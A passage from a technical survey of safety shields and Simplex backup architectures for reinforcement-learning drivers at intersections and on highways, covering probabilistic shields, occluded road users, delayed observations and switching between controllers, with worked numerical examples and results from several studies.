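- An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have taken the safest actions in the situations it did not meet. It allows both gaps, and the risk can reach 0.002.
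- A pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest actions there, so it blocks both gaps and the car always waits.
- A saturated shield settles on one of the gaps, for example the one in light traffic. It keeps to the limit, and it could not allow any more policies without breaking it.

A saturated shield requires a decision about which risky actions to allow. Heck and colleagues build toward one by starting with only the safest actions and adding choices that the policy has proposed, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The shield cannot change during a run, so it blocks a new choice the first time the policy proposes it and may allow it from the next run on. In the example, it would then allow the light-traffic gap on one trip and the heavy-traffic gap on another, and the total risk would again be 0.002.

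Their experiments show that a per-decision threshold can fail badly. In one task, a controller has to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out, and the limit on the probability of failure was 0.01. With a shield that allowed each decision a fixed amount of risk above the safest action, a reward-seeking policy failed with probability 0.479, the same as with no shield. This rule is equivalent to Bouton and colleagues' threshold wherever a risk-free action exists. The new shield kept the failure probability at about 0.01 and allowed 79 percent of the policy's choices, only slightly more than the 77 percent allowed by a shield that permits no added risk. The difference was larger in a drone delivery task with a limit of 0.2, where the new shield allowed 54 percent of choices and the stricter one allowed 21 percent.

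None of these tasks involves traffic. The proofs apply to any Markov decision process with a finite number of states, including a model of an intersection, but it is not yet known how much time a saturated shield would save at a real crossing.

### Where the probabilities come from

All these guarantees depend on the traffic model. Suppose that in the earlier example the true chance of a collision after "accelerate" is 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the chance of clearing the junction is 0.96. The true value is then 0.978, but a shield with the wrong model would still compute 0.988 and allow the action at $\lambda=0.98$. At $\lambda=0.9999$, an error of one in ten thousand can change whether the shield allows an action.

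Bouton and colleagues note that the model should be conservative for the result to hold in the real world. They could not test what happens when it isn't, because their simulated road users followed the same behavior rules as the model. They also assumed that the ego vehicle knows every other car's route, including whether an approaching car will turn. A later section covers road users whose position or intention is uncertain.

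Jansen and colleagues estimate the probabilities by counting how often another agent takes each path when the controlled agent is in a given zone, such as near or far, north or south, and dividing by the total. Grouping positions into zones reduces the amount of data needed and lets them use the same model on a new map. However, they have to assume that the other agent behaves the same way wherever the controlled agent is within a zone, although a few metres could affect whether a driver decides to yield.

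*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the model while the policy is learning. The system records states and actions, estimates transition probabilities from them, and computes a new shield with PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker. It can also use ranges of probabilities and block an action that would be too dangerous at the unfavorable end of the range. Using ranges matters most early in training, when few examples are available. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines uncertain probabilities with a risk budget, so that the limit on total risk holds for the worst case within the assumed uncertainty.

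A designer can therefore use a range instead of a single guess for how often drivers yield. A wide range makes the shield more cautious. If the range includes the possibility that drivers rarely yield, the car may wait as long as it would with a worst-case shield.

### Too many states and too coarse a grid

The total number of states is the product of the number of states for each road user. Bouton and colleagues' grid has 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. The table shows how quickly the total grows.

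| Road users in the model | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle and pedestrian | about 30,000 |
| Ego vehicle and car | about 162,000 |
| Ego vehicle, car and pedestrian | about 23 million |
| Ego vehicle, two cars and pedestrian | about 19 billion |

They avoided the 23 million states by solving the problem separately for the car and the pedestrian, and allowing only actions that passed both checks. When none did, the ego vehicle braked hard, which they consider always safe in this scenario.

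This shortcut weakens the guarantee because each check assumes the ego vehicle will continue in the way that is best for that check alone. Keeping the current speed might pass the check for the car because the ego vehicle could still accelerate out of the junction, and pass the check for the pedestrian because it could still brake, but it cannot do both. Two values above 0.9999 therefore do not bound the combined risk. The shortcut also misses opportunities that arise when road users react to each other, as when the other car stops for the pedestrian and leaves a gap for the ego vehicle.

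Jansen and colleagues reduce the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. In their example of an automated taxi, the model for learning has to record which passengers are still waiting. With 20 pickup points, this multiplies the number of states by $2^{20}$, or about a million. The risk of a collision does not depend on the passengers, so the shield's model can omit them. In their experiments with Pac-Man and warehouse robots, the reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. However, the reduced model must still include other road users, who are the main reason the number of states grows at an intersection.

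The grid causes a separate error. A real car's speed usually lies between two grid points. The shield estimates the value there as a weighted average of the values at the surrounding points, so it can miss a dangerous state between two safe ones.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 2 m from the path of another car, which will reach the crossing point in 2 seconds and won't slow down. The ego vehicle has to travel 15 m to clear that path. It can brake at 4 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s².

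| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance covered in 2 s when accelerating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 2.0 m | 12 m | Stops in time |
| 5 m/s | 3.1 m | 14 m | Collision |
| 6 m/s | 4.5 m | 16 m | Clears the path |

With a grid spacing of 2 m/s, the shield has values only for 4 and 6 m/s, and both are 1. It therefore gives 5 m/s a value of 1, although the true value is 0.

Bouton and colleagues suggest making the threshold stricter to compensate for such errors. At $\lambda=0.9999$, this can work only if the error is below 0.0001, because no probability exceeds 1. A finer grid reduces the error but adds states. Halving both the position and the speed steps multiplies the number of states by about four for each road user, or by about 64 for a scene with the ego vehicle, one car and one pedestrian.

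### Computing the shield while driving

Most of the states in such a model never occur on a given trip, so Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compute the shield as the agent moves in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*. While the agent carries out one decision, the software builds a small model of the situations the agent could face at the next decision and for a limited number of steps beyond it, so that the safety values are ready when the agent has to choose again.

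This approach was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the players must avoid running into each other. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about 3 seconds, and the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. In an earlier study of a similar game, computing the whole shield in advance took about 6 hours for only 10 steps. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, the player never lost through a collision and won about 96 percent of its games, compared with 54 percent without a shield.

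A car has less time than this. The urban set-based shield of Krasowski and colleagues runs a new check about every 0.4 seconds, and at that interval, 17 steps cover only about 7 seconds. The probabilistic shield also doesn't account for anything after the last step, so a designer would still have to require the car to end in an invariably safe state, as the set-based shields do.

Using a finished shield is much faster than computing one. Heck and colleagues' online shield answered about 900 queries per second, including simulation time, on a model with 87,000 states. That model is about half the size of the one for the ego vehicle and a single car. Preparing the basic safety values took less than a second.

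*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) takes parts of this approach further, using the model checker UPPAAL to construct a shield for a left turn at an intersection. Learning took longest with no shield and an ordinary reward function, because the learner had to search more of the model with less guidance. Checking the shielded model before training can reveal mistakes in the shield, and in this study the check found settings in which the car could still come closer to an obstacle than the chosen limit.

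Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, built a probabilistic shield for automated valet parking, with separate models for the car and for a pedestrian in the parking lot. He tested the shield in a realistic driving simulator and compared it with automatic emergency braking. The setting is more realistic than a grid of streets, but the traffic is slower than at an intersection.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) learn how safe a whole sequence of steps is, so they don't need a full traffic model. Their policy chooses among these sequences, called options, such as driving north to the next intersection. For each way an option could unfold, they multiply the safety probabilities of its steps, then average the products. An option made up of the 100 risky moves described earlier would get a value of about 0.905,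 even though each move looks safe on its own. Risk can still build up over several options.

The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by that option's safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the policy gives a probability of 0.8 to an option with a safety of 0.9, and 0.2 to a completely safe one, the riskier option still has a probability of 0.78 afterwards. The shield discourages dangerous choices, but it has no threshold and does not limit the risk to a chosen value.

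Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simple simulator of city streets on a grid. On the larger of two maps, the car had to avoid pedestrians near a school at certain times and a forbidden zone at all times. When the system learned the safety values together with the policy, it had 83 percent fewer violations than a method that limits the expected safety cost. It had almost none when it learned the values beforehand. The tests used error-free sensors and correct safety rules, so the results mainly show that a system can learn to anticipate danger several steps ahead.

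## Crossing when road users are hidden or sensing is noisy

The shields in the previous sections receive the true position and speed of every road user. A real car has only what its sensors detect, and a parked van or a building can hide an approaching vehicle. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV blocked the view. The injuries were minor, and the crash reports assign no blame.

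A designer can program the car to plan as if the worst possible hidden vehicle were there, estimate how likely a vehicle is to be there, or creep forward to see more. Each approach has prevented collisions in simulation, but they differ widely in how long the car waits.

### How a correct check approves a dangerous crossing

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at an intersection and needs 3.2 seconds to clear the crossing lane. A parked van hides everything more than 20 m away on the left. Behind it, 30 m away, a car is approaching at 14 m/s and will arrive in 2.1 seconds. If the shield had the true state, it would block "cross now". But the list of detected vehicles is empty, so the shield applies its check correctly to the wrong input and allows the crossing.

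Small measurement errors can have the same effect. A car 45 m away at 15 m/s arrives in 3.0 seconds, which is too soon. If the sensors measure 46 m and 14 m/s, the calculated arrival time is 3.3 seconds and the shield allows the crossing. Delay also matters, since a car approaching at 15 m/s is 7.5 m closer than it appears in data that is half a second old.

### Belief states

A Markov decision process in which the car cannot observe the full state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The car then works with a belief state $b$, which gives each possible state $s$ a probability $b(s)$. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

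$$b'(s')\propto \Pr(o\mid s')\sum_s \Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The sum predicts how the traffic has moved, and the factor in front of it favors states that explain the observation well.

For example, suppose a car is equally likely to be present or absent on a stretch of road. The sensor misses a visible car 10 percent of the time and reports a nonexistent one 10 percent of the time. If it reports nothing, the probability that a car is there falls to

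$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9}=0.1.$$

An empty sensor reading is evidence of an empty road only where the sensor has a clear view. If a building hides a stretch of road from the sensor, its reading is empty equally often whether or not a car is there, so if the probability of a car was 0.5 before the reading, it stays at 0.5.

Finding the best action for every possible belief takes too much computation in realistic traffic, so driving systems use approximations.

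### Five networks that estimate what is hidden

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) extends the left-turn shield from the previous section to noisy sensors, blind spots and heavier traffic. The shield still blocks actions whose probability of success is below the threshold $\lambda$, but it now uses an estimate of the state.

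The estimate comes from five recurrent neural networks, which retain information from earlier observations. Bouton and colleagues trained each network on a different part of a set of 3,000 simulated 40-second trajectories. The networks receive noisy observations of the ego vehicle, one other car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. Each network predicts the true positions of the car and the pedestrian and the probability that they are present.

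The five predictions together form the belief. When a car passes behind a building, the networks keep estimating its position, and their predictions differ until it reappears. The longer an area stays hidden, the higher the estimated probability of a car there, because new cars appeared at a constant rate in the training data. A particle filter, a standard tracking method, could also have made these estimates in the simulator. Bouton and colleagues hoped that networks would also learn behavior that is hard to model, such as a driver braking hard for a pedestrian, but they did not compare the two methods.

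The shield now uses the full table of about 23 million states, so it can account for interactions between the car and the pedestrian, which it previously checked separately.

For busier scenes, the system forms every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. It always adds an extra car and an extra pedestrian, both marked "absent", because someone could emerge from a hidden area at any time. Three visible cars, two visible pedestrians and one building therefore give $4\times3\times1=12$ cases. The safety value of an action is the lowest value in any case,

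$$P_S(b,a)=\min_i P_S(b_i,a),$$

and the system combines the policy's Q-values in the same way.

Computing time grows with the number of cases. With one pedestrian and more than seven cars, choosing an action took longer than the system's time step of 0.1 seconds. Bouton and colleagues suggest lengthening the step to up to 0.5 seconds and running computations in parallel.

They tested the system in five scenarios of 10,000 runs. In each, the ego vehicle started from rest at a T-intersection without stop signs. The noisy sensors had typical errors of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s and, as in the example above, 10 percent rates of missed and false detections.

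| Scenario | Sensing | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| One car | Noisy | Similar for all policies |
| One car, initially hidden | Noisy, with an obstacle | Similar for all policies |
| One car that yields to a pedestrian | Perfect | Unshielded learner fastest |
| One car that turns left and may yield to the ego vehicle | Perfect | Unshielded learner fastest |
| Stream of cars and pedestrians | Noisy, with obstacles | Learned policies about twice as fast as rule-based ones |

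The learned policy and a hand-written driver had no collisions in any scenario when both used the same shield. In the busiest scenario, the shielded learner was about as fast as the unshielded one. Without a shield, the hand-written driver had fewer collisions when it used the belief networks than when it used raw sensor data.

These results depend on a close match between training and testing. The same simulator, with the same rate of new cars, produced both the networks' training data and the test traffic. The system also assumes that the sensors never confuse one road user with another.

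### What the approximations leave out

Bouton and colleagues handle the uncertainty with a method called QMDP, which averages the values for the possible states:

$$Q(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a).$$

Each $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, assuming the car can observe everything from the next step on. This assumption makes uncertain situations look better than they are.

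Suppose the ego vehicle is about to enter a junction, and a hidden car is equally likely to be near or far. If the hidden car is near, the ego vehicle must brake at the next step to let it pass. If the hidden car is far, the ego vehicle must accelerate, because braking would leave it in the other car's path. If the ego vehicle knew the other car's position at the next step, it could choose correctly in both cases, so entering would have a safety value of 1. If the other car is still hidden by then, the ego vehicle has to guess, and the true value is 0.5.

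QMDP also assigns no value to moving just to get a better view. Bouton and colleagues argue that such moves are unnecessary here because the view improves anyway as the ego vehicle drives toward its goal. That is plausible at a corner, but less so when a bus blocks the view and moves with the ego vehicle.

Using five networks limits how well the system can represent rare dangers. If their predictions count equally, a single network that predicts a collision with certainty lowers the average safety value to 0.8, so any strict threshold blocks the action. But if all five miss the hidden car, the value does not fall.

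Taking the lowest value over all cases does not limit the combined risk, and neither do the separate checks in the earlier left-turn study. With $\lambda=0.9999$, ten cars that each pose an independent risk of 0.00009 all pass the check, although their combined risk is about 0.0009, nine times the limit of 0.0001.

Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that the same rule can be too strict in a crowd. A car may have stopped for one pedestrian, but the system also evaluates that car with each of the other pedestrians, including the "absent" one. In those pairings, the car has no reason to stay stopped, so their lower safety values may keep the ego vehicle waiting.

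### A standing car at the edge of every blind spot

Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024), in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, use a simpler assumption. Their system always places an imaginary stationary car at the start of the nearest partly hidden area and assumes it could accelerate as hard as possible.

The system divides the ego vehicle's path into equal sections and calculates when another road user will enter and leave each one. It also records where intersections begin and end and who has priority. This extends the representation in *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation* (2021). A DQN uses this information to choose an acceleration, and the shield replaces it with braking at 7 m/s² if another road user has priority and

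$$0\le d_{\text{intersection}}-d_{\text{braking}}<d_{\text{threshold}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{intersection}}$ is the distance to the point where the paths cross, and $d_{\text{braking}}$ is the stopping distance. The shield therefore intervenes at the last point where the car can still stop in time.

As written, the condition doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out within the stopping distance. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 14 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the difference is negative and the shield does not intervene, even though braking would reduce the impact speed to about 26 km/h.

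Haritz and colleagues tested six drivers in 1,000 episodes on randomly generated city maps, with 30 to 120 cars and as many pedestrians. They report collisions divided by average speed, so multiplying that figure by the average speed gives the approximate number of collisions.

| Driver | Shield | Average speed (presumably km/h) | Reported collision rate | Implied collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
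| Time-to-collision rule | no | 24.2 | 5.0 | 121 |
| Same rule with creeping | no | 21.0 | 2.43 | 51 |
| Accelerates to 50 km/h | yes | 23.0 | 0.13 | 3 |
| Car-following model | yes | 23.0 | 0.09 | 2 |
| DQN trained on large maps | yes | 19.8 | 0.10 | 2 |
| DQN trained on a small map | yes | 20.1 | 0.05 | 1 |

The shield made a large difference. Even a shielded driver that simply accelerated to 50 km/h had only about three collisions, and it was faster than either learned policy. The paper claims that the better DQN had a 50.5 percent lower collision rate than the other, but this is based on one collision compared with two. According to Haritz and colleagues, other vehicles caused all of the DQNs' remaining collisions. The learned policies' clearest advantage was smoother driving. Relative to their speed, they accelerated less than half as much as the simplest shielded driver.

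A hidden car that is already moving is more dangerous than a stationary one. From 20 m away, a car accelerating from rest at 3 m/s² reaches the crossing point after 3.7 seconds, while a car already driving at 50 km/h reaches it after 1.4 seconds. The shield also needs accurate speeds, distances and turning intentions for the visible traffic, which Haritz and colleagues say would take considerable effort to obtain on a real road.

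### Observations that arrive late

Cano Córdoba designed shields for observations that arrive a fixed number of time steps late. These shields allow only actions that are safe in every state that could have arisen since the last observation.

Suppose the latest observation is one second old and shows another car 40 m from the intersection, driving at 10 m/s. If the car can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², it is now 29 to 31 m away and driving at 8 to 12 m/s. The shield has to allow for all of these possible distances and speeds.

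He tested the shields in CARLA with the simulator's standard driver, which he had made more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection without signals. The model uses 0.5-second time steps and represents distances up to 100 m in 2 m steps and speeds up to 20 m/s in 1 m/s steps. In the other scenario, pedestrians near a crosswalk can move up to 1 m in any direction per time step. The table shows how long each shield took to compute in advance.

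| Delay | Two cars | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1.0 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

The shields prevented every collision in the tests. With longer delays, they braked earlier and for longer. They also switched on and off repeatedly because the worst case they guarded against did not occur. Rounding errors in the model occasionally led to states in which no action was verified as safe, but none of these ended in a safety violation.

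A separate grid-world test measured the lost efficiency. A robot had to collect treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. With a shield that removed unsafe actions before the robot chose, its score fell 40 percent, from 50.1 without delay to 30.2 with a delay of three steps. The number of interventions rose from 117 to 182. This shows that a worst-case shield can become much more restrictive when its information is only slightly out of date, although the result doesn't translate directly to traffic.

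### A probabilistic shield in a parking lot

Cano Córdoba's valet-parking shield addresses uncertainty about where visible pedestrians will go. It models their movements as random, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s in each direction for elderly people, 2 m/s for adults and 3 m/s for children. The car model comes from a detailed simulation of a real vehicle. The shield allows an action if the action's probability of avoiding a collision is at least a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the highest probability among the available actions.

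Each nearby pedestrian gets a separate shield, and the car may take only actions that every shield allows. The shields for two pedestrians could in theory leave the car with no allowed action, but this never happened in the experiments. At parking speeds, hard braking was usually safe for everyone.

The test used 20 random arrangements of pedestrians for 20 seconds each and compared the shield with automatic emergency braking based on time-to-collision. The table gives averages.

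| Measure | Emergency braking only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Brake pedal use (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
| Distance to goal | 13.2 m | 14.2 m | 12.8 m |

The shield alone gave the smoothest ride and kept a similar distance from pedestrians. When both systems were active, emergency braking ran for 8 percent of the time instead of 19 percent, but the car used the brake pedal more and stayed farther from its goal. The differences are uncertain because results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation for jerk of 0.65 to 0.86 m/s³. The thesis gives no collision counts for this test, so the results are stronger evidence about comfort than about safety.

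### Assume the worst, use a probability or creep forward

Assuming the worst case can keep a car waiting forever. In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) assume that a car is driving at the speed limit just beyond the visible part of each crossing lane. They compare a rule-based driver that avoids all risk under this assumption with a DQN penalized for risk. When they limited the sensor range to 40 m, the rule-based driver found no safe way to cross, while the DQN kept moving.

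Their parameters show why. The ego vehicle accelerates at 1.5 m/s² to at most 5 m/s, so it needs about 4.3 seconds to travel 13 m and clear the other car's path. The rule adds a 3-second margin, for a total of about 7.3 seconds, in which a hidden car at 30 km/h covers 61 m. The ego vehicle can therefore cross with a 70 m view, but with a 40 m view it cannot cross however long it waits. The DQN avoids this problem by accepting some risk, but has no safety guarantee.

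The car can brake more gently if the planner accounts for the blind spot early. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching a hilltop, where its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car can stop within 15 m only if it drives at about 11 m/s or less, and its target speed was 15 m/s. They compared a shield that checked an ordinary planner's trajectories with a planner that included the same check. Both cars could stop for a hidden vehicle, but the shield did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, even if the road was empty, while the second planner slowed the car gradually.

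Remembering what was visible earlier also reduces how cautious the vehicle must be. If the first 30 m of a side road were empty one second ago, a car limited to 14 m/s can have travelled at most 14 m into that stretch, so the nearest 16 m are still clear.

In tests by Bouton and colleagues, a shielded policy that assigned a probability to the hidden car crossed about as fast as the other policies when a car was initially hidden. However, a strict threshold can make this approach almost as cautious as assuming the worst case. Suppose the blind spot is 20 m long, cars pass at 50 km/h, and crossing would cause a collision whenever a car is there. At $\lambda=0.9999$, the shield would allow an immediate crossing only if fewer than one car passed every four hours. On most roads, the ego vehicle would have to move up for a better view before it could cross.

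Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested creeping forward in left turns across two lanes. Objects 30, 60 or 90 m long blocked the view, the other cars never braked, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The table gives the range of results across the three lengths, with times for successful runs only.

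| Driver | Reached the goal | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule with creeping | 83.1–87.6% | 0% | 28.6–28.9 s |
| DQN: wait, creep or go | 92.8–96.3% | 3.7–7.1% | 11.7–16.0 s |
| DQN: accelerate, brake or keep speed | 86.2–92.6% | 7.3–13.8% | 9.6–10.3 s |
| DQN: wait or go | 26.3–70.7% | 27.9–36.7% | 12.0–30.8 s |

The DQN that could only wait or go had by far the most collisions, which shows how much the ability to creep matters. The cautious rule had no collisions, but it took about twice as long as the creeping DQN and ran out of time in 12 to 17 percent of runs. Counting each timed-out run as 60 seconds raises its average time to about 33 or 34 seconds. None of these drivers had a separate shield, so the study does not show how much time a shielded policy would need for the same turn.

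How much more a car can see by creeping forward depends on where its sensors are. Suppose the corner of a parked van is 5 m to the side of the ego vehicle's path, and the centers of passing cars are 2 m beyond the van's outer edge. A sensor 4 m behind that edge can see 7.5 m along the lane, and a sensor 1 m behind it can see 15 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.1 seconds. If the sensor is on the roof, 2 m behind the front bumper, the car must creep until its bumper is 1 m beyond the van's edge to see those 15 m. The bumper is then almost in the path of passing cars, and a sensor mounted there would already have a clear view. Bouton and colleagues calculate visibility from the front of the ego vehicle, so a car with roof sensors would see less at the same position than their results assume.

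## Vetoing single actions or switching to a backup controller

After a veto, a shield can let the policy pick another maneuver or hand the whole car to a backup controller. Most of the shields described so far let the policy pick again. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, instead switches full control to a backup controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running.

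### How the Simplex architecture switches

A Simplex system combines an unverified controller that performs well (here the learned policy), a simpler verified backup, and a decision module that determines which of them drives. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

The decision module has to switch while the backup can still prevent a collision. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls the states in which this is possible the backup's recoverable region. For a ground vehicle whose backup simply brakes as hard as it can, the region contains every state in which

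$$\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}<d_{\min},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The module must also allow for the time until its next check. A car at 25 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 39 m to stop. If the module checks every 0.4 seconds, the car travels another 10 m between checks, so the backup has to take over with at least 49 m left, or more if the policy might accelerate in the meantime.

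Hasuo explains that RSS fits this design well. The decision module tests the RSS distances, and the backup carries out the prescribed braking, a step that the RSS mask of He and colleagues lacked. Hasuo also points out two limits. The RSS response can be uncomfortable and waste fuel, so a good policy should rarely trigger it. Each rule covers one type of situation, so the unverified controller drives without protection where no rule exists.

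### Why control returns only with a margin

Suppose the ego vehicle follows a truck at 20 m/s, and the policy accelerates at 1 m/s² whenever it is in control. The backup controller brakes at 4 m/s². With the cautious RSS values used earlier, the required gap is 56.5 m, and it grows by 6.5 m for every 1 m/s the ego vehicle gains. The decision module checks the gap ten times a second and uses the same limit for switching to the backup and for returning control to the policy.

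When the gap becomes too short, the backup controller brakes for a tenth of a second. This lowers the required gap by 2.6 m, so the policy regains control. It then accelerates and uses up that margin in 0.4 seconds. The car therefore brakes twice a second for as long as it follows the truck.

The usual remedy is to have two limits, an arrangement known as hysteresis. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, use margins $\varepsilon<\varepsilon'$. In simplified form, with $g$ for the gap, their rule is:

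- The backup takes over when $g\le d_{\min}+\varepsilon$, where $d_{\min}$ is now the RSS distance.
- The other controller resumes when $g>d_{\min}+\varepsilon'$.

Between the two limits, whichever controller is driving continues. If the limits are 10 m apart, the car in the example brakes for 0.4 seconds about every 2 seconds, which is still an unpleasant ride. For it to brake only every 10 seconds, the limits would have to be 52 m apart. A distance margin alone works poorly when the required distance depends so strongly on speed.

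Eberhart and colleagues therefore describe two further devices. A counter allows a fixed number of returns, after which the backup keeps control. A timer makes the backup drive for a minimum period each time and stops all returns after a set total time. They introduced these devices because no one can prove mathematically that the maneuver ever finishes if control can alternate forever.

### What returning control gains

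Many Simplex systems never return control to the main controller after switching to the backup. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, measured the drawbacks of this in the CARLA simulator. Their main controller was a neural network that drives from camera images, and the backup was CARLA's autopilot. Another network, trained on simulated drives with both controllers, estimated how fast and how safely each would drive in the current conditions.

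Their system switches to the backup as soon as the backup has the better combined score. Before returning control, it simulates possible futures with different weather, traffic and sensor failures, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of switches. The penalty applies only to returns, since penalizing switches to the backup would make the car less safe. Returning is also less urgent, so the planner can take longer. A search with 100 simulated futures took 0.38 seconds on average.

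The table gives median travel times in seconds, from 30 runs on each track.

| Controller | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Track 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | Never finished | 92 | 291 | 85 |
| Backup only | 253 | Never finished | 607 | 186 |
| One-way switch | 251 | Never finished | 565 | 146 |
| Two-way switch, no planning | 129 | 108 | 427 | 117 |
| Two-way switch, planned return | 152 | 111 | 362 | 106 |

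On the three tracks that the one-way system completed, planned returns cut the median travel time by 27 to 39 percent. Planning also reduced the number of returns per run from 1.5–4.7 to 0.7–3.0. Planning mattered more when the researchers blocked a camera during the drive. The two-way system then failed to finish 33 of 120 runs without planning, compared with 6 with planning.

Track 2 shows why the backup needs verification. The autopilot never completed it, and neither did the one-way system that relied on the autopilot.

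### One truck, one closing car, three outcomes

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s in the right lane of a two-lane highway, 100 m behind a truck moving at 22 m/s. In the left lane, another car is 60 m behind and approaching at 30 m/s. The policy ranks "change left" highest, but RSS requires a 120 m gap to the car behind at these speeds, so the lane change fails the test.

A per-action veto removes only "change left" from the policy's options. Suppose the policy picks "slower" and the car decelerates at 1 m/s² until it matches the truck's speed. The other car passes, and the lane change becomes safe once that car is 39 m ahead, about 14 seconds after the first veto.

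In a Simplex system, the backup now drives until, in this example, the other car is 10 m farther ahead than necessary. An adaptive cruise control that slows at 2 m/s² and then follows the truck drives for about 15 seconds. A backup that can only brake at 4 m/s² drives for about 5 seconds, and by then the ego vehicle is moving at only 4 m/s on the highway.

| | Per-action veto | Switch to cruise control | Switch to braking |
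|---|---|---|---|
| Backup drives for | 0 s | 15 s | 5 s |
| Braking that passengers feel | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Lowest speed | 22 m/s | 22 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Closing car in the left lane | Passes undisturbed | Passes undisturbed | Passes undisturbed |
| Any car behind in the right lane | Slows a little | Slows a little | Brakes almost to a stop |

The choice of backup matters more here than the choice of architecture. The veto's one remaining advantage is that the policy can prepare for the lane change while it waits, for example by leaving room to speed up before moving over.

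The condition for returning control also has to cover the left lane. If it covered only the truck, the policy would regain control almost at once and select "change left" again, and the switching would start over.

### What each design must verify and compute

In a Simplex system, the policy can remain a black box because only the backup and the decision module have to be verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative to verifying the backup in advance, in which the system computes safe trajectories while it runs and can return to the latest one at any time. The urban set-based shield does something similar when it carries out the fallback maneuver that it verified with the previous action.

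Treating the policy as a black box can cause unnecessary switches to the backup controller. Eberhart and colleagues assume that their main planner could start moving sideways at any moment, so their decision module tests the car's current position and positions half a lane to the left and right. A slower car close ahead in the neighboring lane can therefore trigger a switch even if the planner was going to stay in its lane. A per-action shield avoids this because it tests a known maneuver.

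A mask needs more computing time than a decision module that tests only the policy's choice. If one test takes 5 milliseconds, a mask over the 64 actions of the urban shield takes 320 milliseconds, while the decision module needs 5 milliseconds plus the time to keep the backup ready. Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey that in complex, time-critical situations, a fail-safe controller may be the only feasible replacement, because finding all the safe actions would take too long.

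The designs also give a learning policy different experience. A mask limits exploration to safe maneuvers but doesn't otherwise change it. According to the same survey, a learner with a fail-safe controller sees the fail-safe action disproportionately often. In the truck example, a policy that decides once a second would make 14 decisions of its own under the veto. Under Simplex with cruise control, it would make none for 15 seconds and get no practice at waiting behind a truck.

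*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) warns that pairing a learned controller with a backup can reduce performance considerably. It proposes using the backup's interventions as examples to correct the learned controller, so that the backup steps in less often.

### Why a per-action shield needs a backup too

In some states, none of the actions available to the policy is safe. Suppose the ego vehicle is following the truck, the left lane is full, and the truck brakes at 8 m/s². The policy can choose "keep speed", "slower" (1 m/s²) or a lane change, but none of these is safe. Braking at 4 m/s² would still prevent a collision, and the shield's approval of the previous maneuver depended on that option. Because the policy cannot brake that hard, a backup controller has to do it.

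For that moment, the shield works like a Simplex system and can oscillate like one. If the policy regains control as soon as a single maneuver passes the shield's check, the car may alternate between braking and accelerating, as in the earlier example. The fallback therefore also needs a margin or a minimum time in control.

Designers have several fallbacks to choose from:

- Braking to a stop is the easiest to verify for vehicles ahead, but it leaves the car standing on a highway or in the middle of an intersection.
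- Adaptive cruise control keeps the car moving, but its proof usually assumes that the car is inside a lane.
- A stored trajectory fits the car's exact situation, but the system must compute a new one before each maneuver.

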